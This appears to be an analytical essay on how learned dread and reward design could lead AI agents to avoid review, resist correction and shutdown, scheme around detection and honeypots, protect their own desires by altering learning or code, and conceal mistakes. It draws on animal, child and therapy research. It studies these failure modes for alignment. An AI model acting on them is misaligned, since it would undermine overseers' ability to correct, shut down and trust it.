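In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, the driving system's fear signal combines the predicted chance of a safety violation over the next few steps with the system's uncertainty about its own predictions. When the signal passes a threshold, an expert controller takes over, and the system learns from what the expert does. The threshold drops in unfamiliar situations, so the expert takes over sooner. When training switched to a new route, fear and takeovers both rose, then takeovers declined as the system adapted.

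In simulated traffic designed to cause accidents, the trained system collided in 13.2% of test scenarios, compared with 43.8% for a standard agent. It drove only slightly more slowly. According to the paper, too much fear makes a driver over-cautious, but in this design a frightened driver also gets more supervision. The same approach could make a software agent ask for a review when it expects to fail.

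## Why misplaced fears persist

The self-driving system could adapt to its new route because the car stayed on the road when the expert took over. An agent that avoids what it fears doesn't get the experience it would need to unlearn the fear.

### Avoidance removes the evidence

Suppose a software agent starts out neutral about review, and a careless reviewer fails its good work, giving it a punishment of −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the Rescorla-Wagner rule moves the valence of review from 0 to −0.5. If the agent submits work only when that valence is above −0.2, it will never submit anything again, so nothing will correct the mistake. The company could force it through a harmless review, but that would raise the valence only to −0.25, which is still too low. A second would raise it to −0.125, and the agent would start submitting work by itself.

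A mistake in the other direction corrects itself. If the reviewer mistakenly gives a reward of +1, the valence rises to +0.5, the agent returns, and ordinary reviews lower the valence again. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) gives the everyday example of people who return to restaurants they like and avoid those where they had a poor experience. They soon find out if they have overrated a favourite, but they never learn that a restaurant where they had one bad meal is usually good.

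Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat that sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. They argue that it can make people and organisations look averse to risk or change when they have simply learned from a biased sample. Suppose an ordinary review is worth +0.2 to the agent, and the one in ten that goes wrong is worth −1. Reviews are then worth +0.08 on average, so the agent should keep submitting. But a single review that goes wrong always lowers the valence to −0.4 or below, and the agent stops. About 65% of such agents stop within 10 reviews, and 88% within 20.

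Slower learning helps, because with a learning rate of 0.1, an accident would move a neutral agent only to −0.1, so it would carry on and recover. Denrell and March reach the same conclusion more generally, and add that imprecise learning and unreliable memory also make a learner more willing to try risky or new things. But such learners also stay longer with options that really are bad. If every review were harmful, the slow agent would start avoiding review only after three of them, while the fast one would do so after one.

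A misplaced fear of review can persist even if the agent still undergoes review sometimes. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that try a disappointing option less often without abandoning it, and the negative bias remains.

Fear may be especially prone to the effect. In *The road not taken* (2026), researchers rigged early evidence to make one of two identical options look better, then had people choose between them repeatedly. The false impression left no lasting bias when good choices earned money, but when good choices prevented something unpleasant, people kept favouring the option that had looked better and misjudged how often each one worked. These were separate experiments, so something other than the unpleasantness might explain the difference. If the result holds up, a brain-like AGI's misplaced fears will probably last longer than its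 misplaced hopes.

Avoidance learning is psychologists' term for how animals and people learn to prevent an expected harm. In Nautilus, Rothbaum explains that people who avoid a situation never learn that their fear of it is unnecessary. Avoidance also seems effective, because each time the agent keeps its work to itself, no punishment follows, just as none would if review really were dangerous.

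Narrow attention can also keep a misplaced fear from being corrected. Researchers have found that people who attend to only a few features when sorting good things from bad can end up avoiding things that would have corrected their mistake. An agent that notices only whether somebody is reviewing its work will avoid every reviewer after one careless one, so it will have no chance to learn that the others are fair.

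A capable agent could work out that its evidence was one-sided. Knowing this wouldn't change the valence of review, just as reading about cocaine doesn't make Byrnes crave it. But it might lead the agent to submit something for review as an experiment, if the thought of finding out was attractive enough to outweigh the dread.

### A fear that confirms itself

On Byrnes's account, a fear can also survive when the agent keeps meeting the thing it fears. In defer-to-predictor mode, the learned predictor's guess becomes the standard for judging itself. If p is the reaction the predictor expects and s is the reaction the innate circuits issue, the predictor learns by

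Δp = α(s − p)

In defer-to-predictor mode, the training signal s equals the predictor's output p, so the error is zero and the predictor doesn't change, however high the learning rate α. The predictor learns only when the innate circuits override it based on separate evidence, or when the situation changes and its new output corrects its old one.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes gives the example of someone whose body reacts strongly to the idea of spiders. A garden spider is harmless, but no signal in the brain indicates that the reaction is unwarranted. The thought of the spider triggers arousal, and the arousal counts as confirmation that it was warranted. Byrnes thinks the person might get over this, but might not, even after thousands of encounters.

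Whether harmless experiences weaken a fear depends on how the learning rule treats them. The forced reviews raised the agent's valence because the rule treated "no punishment" as an outcome of 0, which was better than the agent expected. Standard reinforcement learning does the same. But if an uneventful review counts as no outcome at all, the innate circuits defer to the predictor, and the valence stays at −0.5 however many harmless reviews follow. Byrnes thinks the brain is closer to the second arrangement. A programmer could choose either, and might not realise that the choice determines whether the agent's fears can fade.

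To illustrate how such a fear might end, Byrnes uses a story from the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights in high school. A teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder and wait. After about 15 minutes of terror, the fear suddenly vanished, and Burns went on to enjoy working on ladders. Byrnes suggests that an innate circuit eventually overrode the alarm, because nothing was happening and staying alarmed uses a lot of energy, and that the override gave the predictor an error to learn from. Byrnes believes this explanation but admits that it is speculation on top of speculation.

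He connects the idea to what the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander called "trapped priors" in 2021. A prior is what someone believes before new evidence arrives, and Alexander starts from the theory that people perceive a mixture of raw evidence and prior belief. As an example, Alexander imagines somebody with a phobia of dogs in a locked room with a calm Rottweiler. The person's prior is so strong that they find the experience terrifying anyway, which makes them more afraid of dogs than before. Alexander thinks a system without emotions could also have trapped priors.

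Critics object that in correct reasoning about probabilities, a strong prior slows learning but doesn't reverse it. Suppose someone is 99% sure that a dog is dangerous, and safe dogs are twice as likely as dangerous ones to wag their tails. A wagging tail should lower their certainty to about 98%, and after seven independent signs of this strength they should think the dog is probably safe.

The reversal needs an additional mistake, which several of Alexander's readers tried to identify. One suggestion is that people remember their verdict but forget how sure they were of it. Someone who thinks that 99 of the last 100 dogs were dangerous remembers the Rottweiler as dangerous too and now counts 100 out of 101, treating a judgment that came from their prior as new evidence for it. Alexander concedes that he doesn't know why the brain would weigh evidence so badly. An artificial agent could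 make the same mistake if, for example, it labelled each review "hostile" because it felt dread at the time and then trained on those labels.

Byrnes regards trapped priors and defer-to-predictor mode as the same phenomenon, but in Alexander's version each frightening encounter strengthens the fear, while in Byrnes's an encounter without an override leaves it unchanged.

Evidence from exposure therapy doesn't fit easily with either Alexander's account or Byrnes's. In this therapy, patients face what they fear, and therapists used to think something was wrong if the fear didn't decline during a session. In SSCP's *Transcript of Maximizing Exposure Therapy for Anxiety Disorders*, psychologist Michelle Craske says that in many of her group's experiments, fear stayed high throughout an exposure and the person still did well in the long term. On Alexander's account, these people should have got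 worse, while on Byrnes's, somebody who climbed down the ladder still terrified should have learned little or nothing. Byrnes's account could still be right if the override came later, once the person was safely on the ground, or if people learned something during the exposure that their bodies didn't yet show. Neither addition is implausible, but both weaken the neat explanation of Burns's cure.

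### Safety learned on top of fear

Extinction is the weakening of a learned fear response when the cue repeatedly occurs without punishment. It often leaves some of the fear in place. A response that has disappeared can come back when the cue appears somewhere new (renewal), after an unpleasant event unrelated to the cue (reinstatement), or after time has passed (spontaneous recovery). Many psychologists, notably Mark Bouton, have concluded that extinction mostly adds a new lesson, that the cue is safe here and now, and leaves the old one intact.

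Craske (2014) describes a learned fear as a link between two memories, so that encountering the cue brings the harm to mind. If extinction works by adding a lesson, therapy builds a competing link, and what the person feels depends on which link is stronger at the time.

Even the simple Rescorla-Wagner rule can produce some of this if the agent's surroundings are among the concepts in its thought. Suppose review has a valence of −1, and the company tries to cure the agent with a harmless review in an unfamiliar test environment. The agent expects −1 and gets 0, an error of +1. With a learning rate of 0.5, review rises to −0.5 and the test environment rises from 0 to +0.5. The two now cancel, so the agent looks cured. If the company later punishes it in the test environment for something unrelated, when no review is happening, the environment falls to −0.25.

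| Stage | Valence of review in the test environment | Valence of review in a live project |
|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | −1 | −1 |
| After a harmless review in the test environment | 0 | −0.5 |
| After an unrelated punishment in the test environment | −0.75 | −0.5 |

The middle row shows renewal. A company that tested the agent only in the setting used for treatment would see no fear, but the agent would still refuse to submit live work. The last row shows reinstatement, since most of the fear has returned although nothing bad has happened during a review. In this example, the treatment erased half of the original fear. If extinction leaves the original lesson fully intact, review in a live project would still be at −1.

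The rule can't produce spontaneous recovery, because its weights change only when an outcome arrives. A software agent that stores its weights exactly might never show it. But spontaneous recovery could still appear if designers copied whatever causes it in the brain, perhaps unknowingly.

Exposure therapy nonetheless works. *Use of a Brief Fear Memory Reactivation Procedure for Enhancing Exposure Therapy* (2017) describes robust effects across the full range of anxiety disorders, and reports that research has shifted from showing that the treatment works to explaining how it works and reducing the return of fear. So a learned fear can usually be weakened a good deal in people, though relapse is common enough to be a focus of research. Researchers have had less success in identifying what determines who stays well. In most studies, how far fear fell within a session did not predict the outcome,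 although it had once seemed the obvious candidate.

Therapists also used to combine exposure with relaxation exercises. According to Psychiatric Times, studies that separated the two found that exposure produced the benefit and that adding relaxation didn't increase it. For some patients, including those with panic disorder, relaxation was counterproductive, and the article compares its possible effect to that of taking a fast-acting sedative whenever anxiety rises. This may be partly because these patients need to learn to tolerate unpleasant bodily sensations, which relaxation removes.

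The worked example suggests that fears can also persist because the agent felt calm during harmless encounters. If it feels calm every time, it attributes some of the safety to the calm, just as it did to the test environment. A company could make this mistake by reassuring its agent before each practice review that the result doesn't count. The agent might then still dread reviews that count, even if it is relaxed about the practice ones.

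### Would the agent defend its fears?

In all these cases the agent keeps its fear by accident. A more capable agent might keep it on purpose.

An agent that understands itself well enough to predict that a situation would change its desires can deliberately avoid that situation. Byrnes calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. For example, he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. Programmers would welcome this behavior if they liked the desires the agent was protecting, and regret it if they wanted to correct those desires. A software agent would also have options that people lack. Byrnes suggests it could alter its own learning rates, build a successor that updates differently, or give itself a way to inspect each update and undo it before it took effect.

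He assumes by default that AGIs will want to prevent changes to their desires, because an agent that cares about the distant future expects its plans to go less well if it stops caring. He imagines a man several years into a nuclear disarmament project who is offered a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. The man refuses because he wants the project to succeed and the drug would destroy his motivation.

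An agent could reason the same way about dread. If it wants to finish its project and believes that fear of failure keeps it careful, it would see a course of harmless failures meant to calm it as a threat to the project, and might find excuses to skip them. An agent with no such plan might also skip them, because it finds the thought of a practice failure unpleasant and drops unpleasant thoughts. The company would see the same behaviour in both cases. Forcing the second agent through the exercises should help, but the first would have a reason to look for another way to keep its fear.

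An agent that protects its desires may also protect whatever it happened to learn first. Byrnes notes that the order of training, or even the random numbers used to start it, could affect which desires get locked in. So a fear the agent picked up from one careless reviewer in its first week could persist despite much better lessons later.

Byrnes warns against treating this resistance as inevitable. An agent can have other desires that lead it to accept a change, or even to seek one. People distrust brainwashing, but they are often glad that their desires have changed over the decades, and think of themselves as older and wiser. (A cynic would say that they had no choice and are making the best of it.)

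Dread seems likely to be a desire that an agent would want to change, because it is unpleasant. People with phobias, for example, volunteer for therapy. Byrnes doesn't discuss an agent that removes its own dread, but his model allows for one. The thought "I could stop feeling this" has positive valence if the relief outweighs whatever the agent expects to lose. Suppose that success in a project has a value of 1 to the agent, and that dread subtracts 0.3 over the project. The agent should remove the dread if it thinks doing so would lower its chance of success from 90% to 80%, an expected loss of 0.1, but not if it thinks the chance would fall to 50%, an expected loss of 0.4.

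Such an agent would judge its fears by whether they served its own goals, and its designers might have judged them differently. An agent that mainly wanted high ratings would have little use for a fear of flaws that no reviewer would notice, though that may be the fear the company most wanted it to have. An agent could also keep a misplaced fear because it thought the fear was useful.

Removing a fear would also be much easier for software than for a person because, as Byrnes says, brain surgery is a lot harder than modifying code. An agent without access to its own code could still try to stop thinking about failure. But if a designer had built in involuntary attention to keep the agent focused on its problems, that would not work. The dread would then be harder to bear, giving the agent more reason to seek access to its code. It would be better for the agent to ask the company for help,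 as a patient would.

Some fears last because nothing updates them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes says that halting updates by itself leads to "things like phobias and risk aversion, not 'niceness'". He used to give it a larger role in kindness. In one of his thought experiments, a supernatural being offers him a bubble tea for his spouse if he will destroy a distant planet of happy aliens, and nobody will ever know. He refuses, and he once attributed this partly to the brain's habit of pausing updates to compassion when no people are present. He now thinks he refuses because his reward function responds to the right thing, his belief about whether the aliens are happy, and not because of the pause. An agent whose desires stopped updating just after that careless review would be no kinder to its reviewers, and it would go on avoiding them.

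## Fear of oversight, correction and shutdown

If an agent avoids one careless reviewer, a company can assign another. Dreading oversight, correction or shutdown in general is more serious, because people would use these to find and fix the agent's other faults. The agent would come to dread each in a different way. An overseer is often present when punishment arrives, so the agent learns to expect punishment when an overseer is there. A correction brings bad news and changes what the agent wants. Dread of shutdown is harder to explain, because the agent never experiences being off.

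### Dogs and their handlers

Guard dogs provide some evidence that an overseer can become a warning signal. For *Training dogs with help of the shock collar* (2004), Schilder and van der Borg filmed 107 shocks that trainers in the Netherlands gave to 32 dogs by remote control. Trainers most often shocked dogs for ignoring an order to let go (34 shocks) and for walking ahead of the handler when told to heel (33). The dogs lowered their ears after 46 of the shocks and gave a high yelp after 35, but most reactions lasted only a fraction of a second.

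To look for longer effects, the researchers compared 16 German shepherds that had received shocks in the past with 15 that never had. They used only sessions without shocks, and scored how high each dog held its ears and tail on a six-point scale. On the training ground, the shocked dogs held their ears lower while walking on the lead, during obedience exercises and while escorting a mock criminal. Handlers then took 15 of the shocked dogs and 10 of the others to a park. The shocked dogs again held their ears lower, and during obedience exercises they flicked their tongues more often, a sign of stress.

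Schilder and van der Borg conclude that the dogs had learned to expect something unpleasant whenever the handler was around. A student of theirs had interviewed handlers and trainers, about 75% of whom thought dogs made no such connection. The dogs found it very rewarding to chase and catch the mock criminal, but this didn't cancel the effect.

Orders could become frightening too. One dog received a shock right after the order to heel, before it could obey, and yelped at the next few orders even though no shock followed. A company could make the same mistake by sending its agent a reviewer's comments and the punishment together, so that the agent learns to dread comments rather than act on them.

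The differences between the groups were small. The researchers found no difference in the dogs' tail positions, and in the park they found a difference in only one of the five stress behaviours they could test. Two of the five ear comparisons lose statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, though the researchers argue that the same result is unlikely to recur by chance in so many settings. Trainers had decided which dogs to shock, so those dogs may have been more excitable to begin with. The researchers also regretted not having a stranger walk the dogs, which would have helped show whether the dogs feared the handler. But handlers of the unshocked dogs admitted to using prong collars, beatings and kicks, so a comparison with gently trained dogs might have shown a larger difference.

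The RSPCA (2006), an animal welfare charity, describes a dog whose owner walked it on a lead up to an electronic boundary that gave it shocks. The dog became aggressive when the owner tried to put the lead on in the garden, instead of learning to avoid the boundary. This is a single case, but a clear example of fear attaching to the person in charge. The charity also warns that dogs may learn that shocks come only when they are wearing the collar, and misbehave again once it is off.

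### Rewards that see only behaviour

A dog that behaves only while wearing the collar has learned when it can be punished, and Byrnes expects an AGI to learn this too. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls a reward function behaviourist if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. He thinks almost every reward function in the research literature is behaviourist, and that all such functions would eventually produce an AGI that schemes, meaning it pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to misbehave.

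He argues that, with such a reward function, punishing an agent for lying is the same as punishing it for getting caught lying. Suppose a company catches 80% of its agent's lies and punishes each with −1, while each uncaught lie gives the agent +0.3. An agent with a single concept of lying would value it at −0.74 on average, and would be honest. If it learns to tell the two kinds of lie apart, it will value lies that get caught at −1 and lies that don't at +0.3. Raising the detection rate to 99% would lower the average to about −0.99, but the agent would still value a lie it knew nobody would catch at +0.3.

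Byrnes argues that an AGI can learn "follow the rules unless nobody will find out", despite the objection that learning algorithms favour simple rules and "follow the rules" is simpler. He says existing systems already learn exceptions like this when they help to predict reward. If the game-playing system MuZero can learn that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue, an AGI can learn when it is safe to break a rule. It will also have seen examples, because it has to break rules sometimes to learn what they are, and its overseers won't notice every time.

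A company could set up honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave, and punish the agent for taking them. Byrnes thinks this would mostly teach the agent to recognise honeypots, just as someone who buys a bad scone learns that this scone was bad but still likes good ones. He also imagines a prisoner who was harshly punished for each of several escape attempts. If a riot left the guards dead, the gate open and a bus waiting to take prisoners to safety, the man would surely get on the bus. Byrnes still recommends honeypots as a check, but not as the main way of giving an agent good motives.

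The prison example is persuasive for a prisoner who wanted to leave before anyone punished him and who understands exactly why he failed, but less so for an agent early in training, whose concepts are cruder. Punishment can create a dread of whatever was present at the time, so such an agent might well avoid the open gate for a while. Byrnes's claim is best read as a prediction about what a capable agent will blame for the punishment once it has had time to learn.

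Better monitoring might slow this process. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote in 2022 that he was most optimistic about reward functions that get smarter as the agent does. Byrnes grants that AI assistants might stop an agent from moving from small deceptions to large ones. But they would still miss some violations, so the agent would still learn to prefer undetected ones, and the assistants might be scheming for the same reason.

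*Self-dialogue* (Byrnes, 2025) argues both sides of the question and considers whether the agent would have to think about overseers at all. When a person gets caught breaking a norm, they see somebody notice and scowl a moment before they feel bad, so the bad feeling attaches to the scowl. A company could remove the scowl by pausing the agent after it sends an email, having people grade the email out of sight, and delivering the reward or punishment as the agent resumes. Sending a bad email would then feel bad in itself to the agent.

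This arrangement might have helped the dogs, because there is no visible overseer for dread to attach to. But Byrnes's two sides agree that even in the best case, the agent would come to dislike cheating that outsiders can detect, rather than cheating itself. It would probably notice the pattern, just as someone who has enjoyed twenty dishes containing cashews eventually realises that they like cashews. The agent might then start thinking explicitly about who could catch it.

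Byrnes thinks human morality works differently because our innate social drives respond to what we think as well as what we do. A reward function for an AGI could in principle do the same by reading the agent's internal activity. One reader asked Byrnes whether his argument also rules out every imperfect reward function of this kind, and he agreed that it rules out at least some. If the readings miss certain dishonest thoughts, the agent could learn to prefer thoughts that escape detection, just as it learned to prefer actions that do.

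### Why caution doesn't amount to caring

An agent that fears getting caught may behave well for years, and its overseers may mistake this for caring about them. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes explains that an agent can understand what people want without caring about them. Somebody with no social drives who sees Ahmed queueing for ice cream learns what Ahmed wants and how to get ice cream, but doesn't come to want to fit in with Ahmed or to see him happy. Hunters also understand what their prey wants. If cooperation serves such an agent's interests in 95% of situations, the agent has no reason to cooperate in the other 5%. Byrnes says that psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about other people only taught them to fake empathy better.

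He tests the point on himself in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. If that fully explained his honesty, it would be worrying, because a superintelligent AI could find lies it couldn't imagine getting caught in, and the picture would never come to mind. But he also worries about getting caught in lies that the other person wouldn't mind, and he is hardly bothered by openly disagreeing with people who will think less of him for it. The optimistic side of his dialogue concludes that he takes pride in being honest, and that "Risk-aversion is a very different thing from niceness." A ruthless agent that feared getting caught would wait to act until it had a really good plan.

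A commenter on that essay argues that risk aversion could still be enough for safety. The commenter draws on work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley to suggest that a sufficiently risk-averse AI would accept a small, nearly certain payment rather than gamble on taking over, whatever else it wanted. Byrnes responds with a case where a company asks its AI how to protect the world from a second, dangerous AI. If the company's AI rebels, it has a 50% chance of its ideal outcome and a 50% chance of disaster. If it gives honest advice, people may not follow it, and that also leads to disaster. Unless people are more than 50% likely to follow the advice, rebelling is at least as likely to avoid disaster and brings the AI a better outcome if it succeeds, so making the AI more risk-averse doesn't help.

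This reply assumes that doing as the company asks is also dangerous. When an agent can cooperate safely, the commenter's argument looks stronger, and fear of punishment could produce some good behaviour. But the company would have to keep every rebellion risky and every honest option fairly safe, even as the agent became more capable.

### Correction

When a reviewer tells an agent that its work is wrong, a low rating usually follows, so the agent can learn to dread correction, as a dog can learn to dread its handler. Correction also changes the agent's desires, so an agent that wants to keep its current desires has a reason to avoid correction even if it doesn't find it unpleasant. A person might likewise refuse a drug that would make them content because it would change what they want.

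An agent can come to dread correction after a few punishments, even if it understands nothing about how it learns. Deliberately protecting its goals takes self-knowledge and planning, so if an agent that can't yet plan this way resists correction, the cause is more likely to be dread.

Even a capable agent may protect its goals imperfectly. Byrnes can choose not to smoke, but *Self-dialogue* points out that it is much harder to avoid an experience that begins as a small shift in one's own thoughts. If a company rewards its agent for saying things the agent believes, sooner or later the agent will say something it is only 95% sure of, get the same reward, and then try 90%. Its motive for speaking can drift away from honesty without the agent recognising any single step as dangerous.

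A company could distinguish the two causes by separating the unpleasant event from the change. It could give the agent all the usual criticism but turn off learning, so that the agent doesn't change. Or it could retrain the agent's goals without criticism or low ratings. The agent would have to understand and believe what was going to happen in each case.

| What the company proposes | An agent that dreads correction | An agent that wants to keep its goals |
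|---|---|---|
| Harsh criticism that changes nothing | Tries to avoid it | Has little reason to object |
| Friendly retraining that changes its goals | Has little reason to object | Tries to avoid it |

An agent could resist correction both because it dreads having its mistakes pointed out and because it objects to the change in its goals. The company would then need more than a gentler manner. Letting reviewers point out mistakes without lowering the agent's rating might reduce its dread, but wouldn't address its objection.

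### A state the agent never experiences

An agent has no thoughts and receives no rewards while it is off, so it can't learn from experience what being off is like, but it can learn what tends to come before. If supervisors mostly shut it down after failures, punishment will tend to coincide with a warning message or a person reaching for a switch, and the agent may come to dread these cues. An agent that has never been shut down could also come to dread it through similarity, for example if its dread of an unfinished project spreads to being switched off.

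An agent can become averse to shutdown through planning alone, without ever having been punished. If it has a good world model, it can work out that it won't finish its project if somebody switches it off. If it also cares about finishing, plans that involve being switched off will become less appealing the first time it considers them.

An agent's reaction to shutdown also depends on how its learning rule treats the end of a session. In temporal-difference learning, programmers normally give the final situation in a session a value of 0. Suppose an agent expects future rewards worth +2 when a supervisor switches it off. If it learns from that moment, the prediction error is 0 − 2 = −2, a disappointment. If the agent dreads the rest of its project and expects −0.5 instead, the error is 0 − (−0.5) = +0.5, a relief. It might then try to get itself switched off, much as one of the simulated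 agents with a fear signal headed for danger to end its episode. If the company instead treats shutdown as a pause, after which the agent carries on with the same prospects, the error is 0 in both cases.

People fear death without ever having experienced it. In an exchange with Byrnes, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, argued that this fear is mostly learned. He said babies have no concept of death but do have a general drive for empowerment, roughly the ability to control what happens to them, and this drive makes death look terrible once they understand it. This fits Turner's argument that genes can't locate the concept of death in a brain. Byrnes accepted that avoiding death was a bad example of an innate drive and suggested avoiding bodily injury instead, since pain is innate. He added that people also avoid injury for practical reasons, such as having a big game on Sunday.

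Cannell expects AGIs to need a drive for empowerment or curiosity because the real world, unlike a video game, seldom supplies a score. Byrnes agrees about curiosity, but thinks an agent needs no separate drive for control because it can work out for itself that control is useful. In either case, an AGI could object to shutdown even if nobody had ever punished it. A programmer could weaken a drive for control in the reward function, but would have no such setting to change if the agent wanted control because it helps with nearly every goal.

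### What interruptions teach

A supervisor who stops an agent partway through a task also changes the experience the agent learns from. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016) studied which learning rules this biases. They call an agent safely interruptible if, roughly, interruptions don't teach it to avoid or seek further interruptions. Two standard learning rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ in this respect.

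Suppose an agent can work in a shared workspace, where finishing a task is worth +1, or in a private one with poorer tools, where finishing is worth +0.8. Supervisors watch only the shared workspace. They stop the agent in half of its sessions there, and a stopped session is worth 0. For simplicity, rewards are not discounted.

Q-learning values each workspace by the best action the agent could take next. In the shared workspace, that action is finishing the task, whether or not a supervisor lets the agent do it. Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, so its value for the shared workspace averages the finished sessions with the interrupted ones.

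| Learning rule | Value of shared workspace | Value of private workspace | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | +1 | +0.8 | Shared |
| Sarsa | +0.5 | +0.8 | Private |
| Sarsa, using the action the agent would have taken | +1 | +0.8 | Shared |

The ordinary Sarsa agent learns to avoid its supervisors even though nobody has punished it and it doesn't dread anything. The last row shows a simple fix, in which the programmers ignore the supervisor's intervention when they update the agent's values. Both this fix and Q-learning work only if the agent finishes often enough to learn what finishing is worth.

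Neither protects against a punishment that arrives with the supervisor. Suppose that in half the sessions in the shared workspace, a supervisor looks in as soon as the agent enters and punishes it by −1 for earlier mistakes. The learning rule includes this punishment in the reward for entering. Q-learning values the shared workspace at −0.5 + 1 = +0.5, so the Q-learning agent also chooses the private one.

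A brain-like AGI would probably be biased by interruptions by default. A critic that learns to predict the rewards that actually follow would value the shared workspace at +0.5, as ordinary Sarsa does. Repairing the critic might not be enough, because an agent that plans with a world model could predict that interruptions would stop it from finishing.

### Shutdown in language models

When a language model interferes with its own shutdown in a test, it can be hard to tell why. Suppose an experimenter tells a model to solve ten problems and warns it that the computer will shut down after the fifth. If the model blocks the shutdown, it may be trying to stay on, or it may have interpreted the instruction to solve all ten problems as taking priority. The experimenter can check this by stating plainly that shutdown takes priority. If the interference stops, ambiguous instructions are the better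 explanation.

If the resistance continues, learned dread is still only one possible explanation. The model may be imitating characters who fight to survive, since the human text it learned from includes plenty of them. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers favours success by any means, and he cites reports from heavy users that models trained this way lie and cheat more than earlier ones. A model might therefore block a shutdown because its training rewarded finishing tasks.

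To test for learned dread, an experimenter would need to control the model's history of punishment. For example, they could train two copies on the same tasks, giving one its low scores just before its sessions end and the other at random times. If only the first copy then reacted badly to a shutdown warning, the timing of the punishments would be a good explanation.

### Telling dread from reasoning

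An agent may resist shutdown because it dreads it, or because it has worked out that being off would interfere with its goals. AI researchers call the second instrumental reasoning. New information and experience affect dread and instrumental reasoning differently.

| What happens | If the agent has a learned dread of shutdown | If it is reasoning about its goals |
|---|---|---|
| It learns that a colleague will finish its project | It stays nearly as reluctant | It stops resisting, if finishing was all it cared about |
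| It goes through many harmless shutdowns | It usually becomes less reluctant | It changes only if it learns something about the consequences |
| The usual warning appears in what it knows is a drill | It still reacts | It ignores the warning |
| A budget memo implies that the company will soon switch it off | It may not react, if no memo came before past shutdowns | It acts on the memo |

These predictions follow from the learning rules, and none is conclusive alone. A learned dread can persist through harmless shutdowns for the same reasons other misplaced fears persist, and it can spread to a memo because of what the memo means. An agent that reasons may also have goals besides finishing the project, so it might resist even when a colleague is ready to take over.

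The agent's choice of action also helps show whether it is reacting to a warning or reasoning about shutdown. An agent that repeatedly closes the window with the shutdown warning is probably reacting, since this relieves dread but doesn't prevent the shutdown. An agent that quietly arranges for a backup copy well before any warning appears is probably reasoning. Byrnes's prisoner who gets on the bus is also reasoning, since he wanted to leave all along and only the risk has changed. A prisoner with a strong learned dread of the gate might hesitate even if he knew the guards were dead.

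Dread is easier to detect than reasoned resistance to shutdown, because an agent that reasons well may also reason about the test. Byrnes expects very powerful AIs to be able to tell honeypots from real opportunities. If such an agent wanted to stay on, it would have good reason to accept every practice shutdown calmly, so the company would learn very little from its calm.

Dread can also drive an agent's reasoning about shutdown. An agent that dreads being switched off may plan carefully to prevent it, and from outside this would look like an agent protecting its project. If harmless shutdowns reduced its dread and it then gave up its plans, the dread was probably behind them. If the plans continued, the company would have spent its time treating the wrong problem, and the agent would have gained a lot of experience with the shutdown process that might help it resist.

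## Fear of noticing and reporting one's own mistakes

Reviewers can't check everything an agent does, so a company has to rely on the agent to report some of its own mistakes. Suppose a software agent deletes a file of customer records that it should have kept. It may know what it did and say nothing. Or it may never form the thought "I deleted the wrong file", because the first hint of that thought feels bad and the agent drops it. The company hears nothing in either case, but the two failures need different remedies, and an obvious remedy for deliberate silence makes the agent less likely to notice its mistakes.

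### When it pays to report

An agent that knows about its mistake has a choice. Let the punishment for a mistake that comes to light be 1. If the agent says nothing, the company finds the mistake with probability p and adds a penalty k for concealing it, so silence costs p(1 + k) on average. If the agent reports the mistake, punishment is certain, but the company reduces it by a share d. Reporting is the better choice when

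1 − d < p(1 + k)

Suppose the company finds 30% of unreported mistakes. If it adds no penalty for concealment, it has to forgive more than 70% of the punishment for a reported mistake. If it forgives nothing, k must be above 2.33, so the company has to punish a concealed mistake it finds more than 3.33 times as much as a reported one. Doubling every punishment makes no difference, because both sides of the inequality double.

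Parents face the same problem. Brock University's *Brock research provides tips to reduce children's lying* (2024) suggests taking away a child's screen time for one week instead of two if the child owns up, and explaining that the punishment is shorter because the child was honest. This halves the punishment, so d is 0.5. With no extra penalty for lying, the child is better off owning up only if the parent would otherwise find out more than half the time.

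An agent may also dread the act of reporting, for instance because earlier reports led to punishment. If that dread adds 0.2 to the penalty for reporting, the total is 1 − d + 0.2, and d must be above 0.9. If it adds 0.3 or more, even complete forgiveness isn't enough, and the company would have to reward the report.

Dread discourages reporting even more when the agent is unsure whether it made a mistake. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the deleted file mattered. The expected punishment is half as large whether or not it reports the deletion, but writing the report feels just as bad. With a dread of 0.2, d would have to be above 1.1 for the agent to report it. A company that forgave 95% of the punishment would therefore hear about the mistakes its agent was sure of but not about its suspicions, even though suspicions are often the most useful thing to hear early.

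Forgiving reported mistakes also weakens the deterrent against careless work. With p at 0.3 and no concealment penalty, an agent will report its mistakes only if the punishment for a reported mistake is less than 0.3. The company can't use a larger punishment to motivate careful work and still get honest reports unless it penalises concealment or gets better at finding mistakes itself.

### Children who expect punishment

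*Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (2011), by psychologists Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee, compares three- and four-year-olds from two private schools in the same West African neighbourhood. Teachers at one school beat, slapped and pinched children in public for offences as small as forgetting a pencil, while teachers at the other scolded them or gave them time-outs. An experimenter told each child not to peek at a toy, left the room, and later asked whether the child had peeked.

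Most of the 84 children in *Punitive environments encourage children to tell lies* (2018) peeked at the toy, and those from the punitive school were as likely to peek as those from the other school. But 94% of the peekers from the punitive school lied about it, compared with 55% from the other school. They were also better at keeping up the lie. Almost 70% said they didn't know what the toy was or deliberately guessed wrong, compared with 17% of the children from the other school.

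The experimenter hadn't threatened anybody, so the children from the punitive school may have carried their fear of punishment over to a new adult. They may also have had more practice at lying. The study was small, and because parents had chosen the schools, the families may have differed in other ways.

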